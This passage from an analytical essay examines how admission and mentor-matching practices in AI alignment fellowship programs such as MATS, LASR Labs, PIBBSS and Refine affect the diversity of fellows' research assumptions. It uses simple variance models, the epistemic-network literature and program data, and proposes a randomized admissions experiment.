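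Two mentors, one with each view, have equal numbers of places and choose from an evenly split pool. If they ignore views, both streams are mixed and the variance in views across the cohort is about 1. If they take only people who agree with them, the variance within each stream is 0, and fellows with different views no longer work in the same stream. The cohort's variance is still 1, because half the cohort holds each view.

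If mentors with the view +1 control 90% of the places and all mentors take only like-minded applicants, 90% of the cohort will hold that view, and the variance will fall to 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.36. The fall is due entirely to the division of places, because the applicants and the mentors' preference are the same as before.

Real mentors are unlikely to admit only people who agree with them, so the table also includes weaker preferences:

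| Like-minded share of each mentor's picks | Variance within a stream | Cohort variance, places split 50:50 | Cohort variance, places split 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

A moderate preference for mentees who share a mentor's assumptions narrows the cohort's range of views surprisingly little, even when the mentors' own views are very unevenly distributed. The loss becomes serious when the preference is strong and the mentors' views are also uneven.

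Whether an imbalance between views grows over time depends partly on the applicants. If each cohort's views determine how the next places are divided, but the applicant pool stays evenly split, new applicants keep restoring the balance. A 90:10 split would fall to 66:34 and then to about 56:44 if mentors gave 70% of their places to like-minded people. If mentors take only like-minded people, the split stays at 90:10. In the false-paradigm model, by contrast, students adopt their advisor's view, so no outside pool can correct the imbalance. Something similar could happen in alignment if applicants study whichever agenda offers the most places.

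Variance also fails to capture what may be the worst loss, the disappearance of a view that no mentor holds. Suppose 45% of applicants hold each of the two views and 10% hold a third, halfway between them, which no mentor shares. The variance among applicants is 0.9. If the two mentors have equal numbers of places and take only like-minded people, the cohort's variance rises to 1 even though the third group is gone. The chance that two randomly chosen people hold different views is a better measure here, and it falls from 58.5% to 50%. In a cohort of 120, selection that ignored views would have given the third group about 12 places.

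A program with a balanced range of views can still lose early criticism if everyone within each stream shares the same assumptions. A fellow who would have pressed a team to test its assumptions may be in a rival stream and not hear about the project until it is finished.

### How MATS decides which agendas get places

The division of places depends on which mentors MATS accepts and how many fellows it gives each of them. In its winter 2023–24 program, mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of fellows' talks. MATS decided this was too much and planned to shift places toward evaluations, oversight and control. It also planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

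MATS described its selection process for winter 2024–25 as a "chain of trust", in which MATS chooses advisors, advisors help choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and ended up with 12. The advisors rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas of expertise, and the median applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.

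The band from 5 to 7 matters because averages penalize agendas that divide opinion. If one advisor gives a mentor 9 and three others give 4, the average is 5.25. A mentor who gets 7 from all four is accepted without discussion, while the divisive mentor gets in only if MATS decides that their agenda deserves a place anyway. MATS said it used this discretion partly to counter possible biases among its advisors, and that it paid special attention to specialists' ratings when choosing mentors for some neglected areas.

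The program's tracks give a rough idea of the results:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and by far the lowest acceptance rate. Half of the advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, so if they favored their own field, it didn't help those applicants much. The advisors may have been harsher on work they knew well, or MATS may have limited the number of interpretability mentors regardless of ratings. The published figures aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

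The range of views among fellows depends more on how many fellows each track has than on how many mentors it has. Interpretability researchers made up 18% of the mentors but supervised 23% of the fellows, because they had more fellows each. Governance had 16% of the mentors but only 10% of the fellows. Even so, two randomly chosen fellows had about a 78% chance of being in different tracks, and five tracks of equal size would have raised this only to about 81%.

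The cohort was about as varied by subject as it could be, but people in the same track don't necessarily share a framing. Two interpretability mentors can disagree about whether anyone will ever fully reverse-engineer a network, while an interpretability mentor and an evaluations mentor may share most of their assumptions about how AI will develop. The agency track also grouped agent foundations with cooperative AI and value learning, so very few of its ten fellows may have worked on agent foundations. Only one of the 12 advisors worked in that area.

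The advisors' own views therefore influence which framings survive. MATS didn't publish their names at first, and one commenter objected that statistics about their fields and employers weren't enough for outsiders to audit the process. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, but later named ten of the 12, including Nanda. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. It kept the same ten advisors for summer 2025 and added five.

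A list of names lets people in the field judge whether the advisors disagree enough. Knowing how the ratings varied for each accepted and rejected mentor would be more useful, because a program could have advisors with different views and still keep only the agendas that all of them find acceptable.

### Whether separate groups help a field find the truth

If MATS keeps its mentors varied, streams in which mentor and mentees think alike might even help the field. Zollman (2009) argues in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that scientists should keep pursuing rival ideas for a while, and that a community can achieve this by limiting the information each scientist receives or by having scientists with extreme beliefs.

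*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains this kind of model with an example about doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether it is better or worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug they think is better, sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, then updates their beliefs and chooses again.

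The doctors may all give up on the new drug too early. Once nobody prescribes it, no new data can reveal the mistake. This can easily happen when the difference is so small. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the new drug will help fewer than half about 46% of the time. If every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky batches can persuade the whole group. If doctors are arranged in a circle and see only their two neighbors' results, some will probably keep using the new drug long enough to find out that it works. Doctors in a circle take longer to agree but are more often right.

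Choosing mentees who agree separates people by belief, but fellows from different streams still attend the same program, read the same papers and see one another's results. Like-minded streams resemble scientists with extreme beliefs more than scientists with limited information, because a team of believers will keep working on an agenda after results that would have made others quit. Zollman warns against combining the two, since scientists who have both extreme beliefs and limited information never agree on the truth. Streams that choose people who agree should therefore be especially careful to follow what rival streams find.

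Rosenstock and colleagues also showed that separation helps less often than Zollman's results suggest. They reran an earlier version of his model with a wider range of settings. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished by 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from separation. With 100 doctors and the new drug working 50.1% of the time, as in the original, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The circle always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

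Separation helps most when there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the options. Parts of alignment probably fit that description. But in the model, every patient who takes the new drug provides some evidence about it. Alignment experiments often provide much less evidence about the agenda behind them, so a group could work on an agenda for years without learning whether it was worth pursuing.

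Groups also have other ways to avoid settling too early. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having researchers keep exploring both options, and requiring more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory. Both approaches let researchers use all the available data. In a related model, Kummerfeld and Zollman found that well-connected groups do better than groups connected in a circle when researchers often try the option they consider worse. A mentor could do something similar by setting aside part of a project for a test that supporters of a rival agenda consider important, even if everyone on the team expects it to fail.

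The broader claim that a field needs a period of diversity has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues say it holds in all the models they discuss, whatever produces the diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes the same case for teams in general. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science? (2023)* points out that if diversity lasts too long, a community may be slow to adopt a theory that works.

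A program that protects rival agendas also needs a way to stop funding one that has failed. MATS can do this each time it chooses mentors. When it reduced interpretability's share, though, its stated reason was that the agenda had become over-represented, not that interpretability doesn't work.

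## Do agenda-agnostic admissions reduce the effect?

A program can vary its mentors, as MATS does, or give them less say in choosing fellows. A fully agenda-agnostic program would admit people regardless of which agenda they favor and match them to mentors afterward. Few programs do this. Some score applicants centrally but let mentors make the final choice, some take one application for many mentors, and some admit people before anyone has settled on a project. One program, Refine, sought people with unusual framings. In each case, it matters who can turn down an applicant for seeing the problem differently, and at what point.

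### A central score before mentors choose

For summer 2026, MATS gave each empirical applicant a composite score between 0 and 4. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical score is machine-learning engineering, 30% is software engineering and 20% is mathematics. Before adding the parts together, MATS multiplies research skills by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. (Applicants formally applied to streams only after this scoring, so MATS presumably went by the streams they had marked as interesting in Stage 1.)

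An invented applicant scores 4 for research, 3 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills:

| Relevance of experience | Research skills after the multiplier | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Adjacent | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Distant | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The same applicant would score 0.8 points higher if their research experience were directly relevant. Someone with directly relevant experience and the same other scores would also get 2.7 with a research score of only 2.4. An applicant whose experience counts as distant can score at most 3.2, even with full marks for everything else.

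Losing points can reduce an applicant's chance of reaching the stage where mentors choose. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, nearly everyone in the top fifth by composite score reached that stage, compared with 58% of the next fifth and 31% of the middle fifth.

The multiplier measures an applicant's familiarity with a stream's kind of work rather than belief in its agenda, so a disillusioned interpretability researcher would still get 1.0 for an interpretability stream. One sensible reason to discount less related experience is that a newcomer would need much of a short program to learn the methods. But the discount most affects people whose kind of work has no stream, because their experience wouldn't count as direct for any stream they could apply to. A central score of this kind therefore depends on which agendas the program already offers.

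### How a central score can inherit mentors' preferences

MATS chose the weights by judgment and then checked them against the streams' decisions. It took 480 empirical applicants with complete scores, 65 of whom at least one stream had ranked, and calculated which weights would best predict the ranking:

| Component | Weight MATS used | Weight that best fits the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after the multiplier | 0.50 | 0.57 |
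| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The fitted weights raised the AUC from 0.674 to 0.710, but the two 95% intervals overlap heavily, and the gain is probably overstated if MATS fitted and tested the weights on the same people. Weighting all five components equally gave an AUC of 0.675, almost the same as the original formula. MATS concluded that its weights were reasonable and its multipliers "essentially optimal".

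Here "optimal" means that the multipliers predict mentors' choices about as well as any others MATS tried. If mentors prefer familiar work, a score that predicts their choices well must also rate familiar work higher. Under the fitted weights, the invented applicant would lose 0.91 points for distant experience instead of 0.8. MATS could adopt those weights in good faith to improve accuracy, and so apply the mentors' preference to people whose applications no mentor reads.

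The check also leaves out most applicants whom the multiplier pushed below the cutoff, because they never reached a mentor. Nobody knows how many of them mentors would have wanted. MATS tried only multipliers between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it didn't test counting that experience in full. To avoid the circularity, MATS would have to compare the scores with something that mentors hadn't decided, such as a blind assessment of each applicant's research.

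This could matter more in later cohorts. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* notes that streams ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring part of the Stage 3 pool, and cites this as support for using the composite as a hard floor. A floor would save mentors a lot of reading, but would also exclude the rare applicant whom one mentor would have picked despite a low score.

Human reviewers don't make a central review neutral either. The partly central review for the previous cohort, 9.0, scored applicants on their motivation to work on AI safety, which is fairly close to testing whether they accept the premise. The 2026 composite leaves motivation out, though the risk-ranking score also entered the process before mentors chose.

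MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that the four scores from the 9.0 review explained about 18% of the variance in mentors' later ratings of 59 fellows in that cohort. A cruder automated method, in which a language model sorted each person's skills into three levels and MATS counted them, explained about 6%. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair to the 2026 system, because it didn't run the full scoring rubric on the older applications. The result still suggests that the human reviewers noticed something mentors cared about, which could have been ability, agreement or both.

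Mentors' average ratings changed little between cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, but these averages don't measure the range of fellows' views. A mentor with two like-minded fellows and a mentor with two productive dissenters might both give an average of 7.5.

### How much mentors still decided

Central review left mentors with a great deal of choice. They could see the language model's recommendations to advance or reject each person for their stream, but didn't have to follow them. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 recommendations about people who had applied to the stream in question. The model recommended advancing the applicant in 8,340 cases, and streams ranked 251 of these applicants (3%). Streams also ranked six of the 803 applicants it had recommended rejecting.

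Lee Sharkey's stream had recommendations on 396 applicants and ranked five of them, while Demski's had recommendations on 60 and ranked 13. If only one in twenty applicants to a stream like Sharkey's shared the mentor's framing, there would still be about 20 of them, or four for every place on the list. A mentor who wanted agreement could easily find it in a pool that size, however neutrally the program had screened it.

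Applicants' choices remained important too. MATS reports that of the 108 people who accepted offers, 66 joined one of their top three streams, 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined a stream that wasn't on any preference list they had submitted. Because applicants self-select, matching them with streams they prefer would tend to produce like-minded pairs even if mentors didn't care whether mentees shared their assumptions.

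### One application for many mentors

A shared application weakens the link between an applicant and any single mentor. In MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, one application covers every mentor in the group, though applicants can name people they especially want to work with. The 13 mentors listed all work at Anthropic, in areas from interpretability and AI control to security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration).

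Researchers from Anthropic and other organizations pitch projects, and fellows spend about a week trying some. Fellows can also pitch their own. The stream assigns projects from the second week. A researcher who pitches a project becomes its primary mentor and, according to MATS, the main decision-maker on its milestones.

Agenda-agnostic admissions postpone much of the sorting until after admission, when fellows know more. An applicant who doubts interpretability doesn't have to convince an interpretability researcher to admit them, and can choose a control project later. Fellows will presumably still favor pitches that fit their assumptions. But a fellow who disagrees with one mentor can join another team, whereas in an ordinary stream that disagreement might have kept them out.

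The megastream's range is narrower than its list of topics suggests. Its projects involve running many machine-learning experiments, and its mentors want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", so it offers little to someone who thinks experiments on current models can't answer the main questions. The later version, MATS's *Anthropic*, keeps the trial week but limits the coalition to mentors from the company.

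Pooling applications can also hurt unusual applicants. If each of 13 mentors, deciding separately, has a 5% chance of wanting such an applicant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. This figure is too high if colleagues at one company don't judge independently, which they probably don't. If the group admits only people whom most of its members want, the chance is close to zero. Pooling helps unusual applicants only if one mentor's support is enough to get them in.

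### Admitting people before matching them

Anthropic uses a similar process in its Fellows Program. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with them. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine-learning experience. Matching has come late in the process since the first cohort, when Anthropic scheduled it for March 2025, the same month fellows were due to start.

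However, all the projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full-time. Fellows can choose freely among Anthropic's mentors, but they may still have no way to work on an agenda that none of those mentors thinks is worthwhile. Even if admissions ignore the differences between mentors, they can still select applicants who share the assumptions all the mentors hold.

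LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, comes closer to agenda-agnostic admission. Applications for its winter 2027 round closed on September 20, and LASR planned to announce the supervisors over the following couple of months. Applicants therefore couldn't apply because they admired a supervisor or tailor their answers to that supervisor's posts. LASR makes offers in November after a skills assessment and an interview.

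LASR participants spend their first week, "week 0", critically evaluating a handful of projects. They then state their preferences, and LASR forms teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor. LASR explains that equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance, so choosing between them is part of doing research. The week gives participants some practice in questioning a project before committing to it, which few other programs seem to build in so deliberately.

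Placing fellows in teams may also help. If one fellow in five doubts the approach behind a project and LASR assigned people at random, a team of four would have a 59% chance of including at least one doubter, compared with 20% for a mentor with a single fellow. The real chances are probably lower, because doubters will often ask for a different project.

LASR selects, at least indirectly, for applicants who accept the premise that AI poses an existential risk. Every project has to address that risk through a concrete threat model, and applicants should be able to develop a theory of change, an account of how their research would reduce the risk. LASR also chooses the handful of projects offered in week 0, so participants' freedom of choice depends on how varied those projects are.

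PIBBSS recruits more widely but matches fellows with mentors earlier. It looks for PhD students, postdocs and people with similar experience, in fields including neuroscience, ecology, linguistics and philosophy. About 20 fellows will take part in its program in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. They didn't need a project when they applied, but they developed a proposal and found a mentor during the interview rounds, before final decisions were due. A linguist with a strange idea is more likely to apply to PIBBSS than to a stream on AI control, but presumably still needs a mentor willing to take on the idea before PIBBSS admits them.

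| Program | Who admits | When people get a project or mentor | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MATS stream, summer 2026 | MATS, from mentors' ranked lists | At admission | Mentors rank applicants, who state preferences |
| MATS megastream | The group, through one application | From week 2 | Fellows try projects and state preferences |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | After admission | Fellows choose among mentors' pitches |
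| LASR Labs | LASR | After week 0 | LASR forms teams from preferences |
| PIBBSS | PIBBSS | During interviews, before the decision | Applicants and PIBBSS find a mentor |

### What blind admission would do to the pairs

Admitting people without regard to their views doesn't add mentors who hold less common views. Suppose a program has 120 places, mentors with one view control 108 of them, mentors with a rival view control the other 12, and applicants are evenly split between the two views. If every mentor gives 90% of their places to people who agree with them, 82% of the cohort will hold the majority view, and 12 fellows will have a mentor who disagrees with them.

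A program that ignored views would admit about 60 people from each side. Only 12 of the 60 who hold the minority view could work with a mentor who shares it. The other 48, or 40% of the cohort, would have to work with a mentor who disagrees. The cohort would be more varied, but four times as many pairs would be mismatched, which would make delegation harder.

Some of the variety would probably not last. If half of those 48 people adopted their mentor's view during the program, 70% of the cohort would leave with the majority view. That is still better than 82%, but much of the gain would be lost within twelve weeks. Blind admission works best with a varied set of mentors. Without one, disagreements that would have come up during admission mostly come up in weekly meetings instead.

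Doctoral programs face a similar choice about when to match students with labs. Many, especially US life science programs, admit students first and have them spend several weeks in each of a few labs before joining one. Others match students with a lab before admitting them. LMU Munich's *Selection Procedure*, for example, describes a graduate school that invites candidates to join once they have met its criteria and matched with a host lab.

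A laboratory rotation lets a supervisor watch someone work before committing to them. In the screening models, this reduces the noise that makes unfamiliar applicants look risky, so it should help people whose earlier work the supervisor couldn't judge. The megastream's trial week is a much shorter version. But a supervisor can usually still decline a student after a rotation, and some students finish their rotations without a lab. The argument for rotations is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether labs that use them end up with a wider range of views.

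Programs could also have randomly drawn reviewers, rather than mentors, judge applicants. The Spanish judicial exams drew reviewers at random, and expert committees still recruited people who were slightly stronger in the experts' own subjects. Random selection stops applicants from choosing a sympathetic judge, but it doesn't change what the judges value.

A lottery could make things worse for people with minority views. If one reviewer in ten shares an applicant's bet and would accept them 30% of the time, while the others would accept them 10% of the time, a random reviewer would accept them 12% of the time. If they could apply directly to a mentor who shared their bet, their chance would be 30%. Candidates in Akerlof and Michaillat's model do better for the same reason when they can pick a judge from their own side.

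### Refine's search for unusual framings

Adam Shimi, who worked at the alignment company Conjecture, tried a more radical approach. He wanted more people to do conceptual alignment research, the study of what the problem is and how anyone might solve it, and to have their own agendas. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that mentorship by established researchers gives newcomers "ontological commitments", assumptions about what the problem consists of that make very different approaches hard to explore later. He described MATS as an accelerated PhD that produced researchers for existing agendas.

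Shimi was concerned with what mentors teach, so his concern would apply even if a mentor chose fellows by lottery. He also thought people overestimated how much literature, mathematics or machine learning a conceptual researcher needs to know, and that newcomers without connections could hardly get feedback on their ideas.

Shimi's answer was Refine, a three-month research incubator modeled on programs for startups. He acted as a generalist mentor who could see value and problems in almost any approach, and he didn't want participants to work on his own ideas. He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to weird ideas and frames, and last for an understanding of alignment. Most MATS mentors would probably rank an understanding of alignment above access to weird ideas.

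He chose five people: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, so none was British or American. Their exposure to the field was less unusual. Two had already been deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before the program began, participants read posts by five alignment researchers who disagree in important ways, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant came up with an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and either wrote it up and dropped it or developed it further.

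Five established researchers agreed to look at some of the results and say whether they found them exciting. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, had also written posts on the reading list. So even a program built to escape existing framings used established researchers to introduce the problem and judge the answers. Shimi probably could not have avoided this entirely, since someone had to decide whether the work was relevant to alignment, but it meant that anyone with a new agenda had to impress researchers who already had their own.

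Shimi reported on the first cohort that November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still building a bet, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted more skills before working directly on alignment. Shimi scored this as zero out of five against the goal of radically different agendas.

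He was happier with other results. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the program. Several alignment researchers told him that participants deeply understood the problem by the end, although some participants had already been working in alignment before the program, and other researchers gave negative feedback.

Shimi blamed the shortfall partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, which drew applicants who resembled one another in many ways. He wrote that he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist that way. This is induced homophily again, even though Shimi was actively trying to choose unusual people. Even PIBBSS, which he thought had assembled a more diverse group, had trouble attracting people from the social sciences.

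He also thought he should have selected more strongly for traits that independent researchers need. These included wanting to start on conceptual alignment immediately, coping with the strain of working alone, generating ideas, and being able to make mistakes and update. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one. He would also have spent more of the early weeks surveying the field and finding holes in people's models of alignment.

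He then questioned the goal of creating researchers who might find new directions. Doing so leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, and he doubted this was wise if time was short and he had a plan of his own. He planned no further cohorts. Other programs had grown in the meantime, and he thought the main thing they still wouldn't do was reach people with very different backgrounds.

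Zero out of five is weak evidence that the approach can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time. Shimi also judged them a few weeks after the program ended, when most new agendas would barely have started, and he had no comparison group. For a field that needs only a few new agendas, a program in which one in twenty participants succeeds might be well worth funding.

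Refine is more informative about where uniformity comes from. No mentor chose participants to fit their own agenda, and the program's one mentor wanted to be surprised, yet the work still ended up fairly close to existing approaches. Recruitment from a few communities and shared background reading may be enough to produce this similarity. If so, changing how mentors select mentees would remove only part of the effect.

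AFFINE, a more recent alignment seminar, relied on intensive peer tutoring and focused on "frame-finding", which is similar to Shimi's interest in frames. It also focused on the "deep, fundamental difficulties" of alignment, a more natural starting point for someone with Soares's view of the problem than for someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve most of it.

### Measuring a change in admissions

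No alignment program seems to have measured the range of its fellows' assumptions before and after changing how it admits people. MATS had a good opportunity to do so when it centralized its review for 2026, but the data it collected can't show how far fellows agree with their mentors. Refine's cohort suggests that nationality and academic discipline are poor substitutes for measuring assumptions directly.

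Even with the right questionnaire, a year-to-year comparison would be hard to interpret. Between cohorts, a program may add mentors, open new tracks or advertise in different places, and applicants' views may shift because AI has changed. Running two admission rules in the same round would be better.

Some universities already allocate projects without letting supervisors choose their students. Imperial College London's *Supervisor-Proposed Projects* describes two rules for allocating master's projects. If the main supervisor works at Imperial, an algorithm matches students to projects by their preferences and academic performance, without consulting the supervisor. If the supervisor works elsewhere, Imperial shortlists candidates by academic performance, and the supervisor chooses among them after reading their CVs and motivation letters. Comparing the two groups wouldn't fairly test the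 effect of supervisor choice, because outside projects may attract different students, but an alignment program could assign the rules at random.

Suppose MATS did this with 120 places. All applicants would first pass the same skills test, in which experience in distant fields would not count for less. Mentors would fill 60 randomly chosen places as they do now, and an algorithm would fill the other 60 using applicants' preferences. Mentors could refuse an algorithmic match only by recording a specific skill the applicant lacked, and the researchers would count the refusals.

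Mentors and applicants would fill in the private questionnaire proposed earlier. The researchers would then compare how often fellows agreed with their own mentor under each rule, and how likely two randomly chosen fellows were to disagree. If mentors picked like-minded people 70% of the time and the algorithm did so 50% of the time, one cohort would have about a 63% chance of detecting the difference. Two cohorts would raise that to about 90%.

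The algorithm might not reduce agreement to 50%, because applicants would still tend to choose mentors they agree with. The algorithm could also fill a third group of places at random from the qualified applicants willing to work in the stream. This would show how much of the agreement came from applicants' preferences, but the study would need more cohorts. Fellows would answer the questions again at the end of the program and a year later, so that the researchers could distinguish those who arrived agreeing with their mentor from those who were persuaded.

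The researchers would also need answers from everyone who applied, including people the program rejected before any mentor saw them. If few applicants have unusual framings, the program should change where it advertises. If such people apply but rarely pass the central screen, it should look first at its scoring formula.
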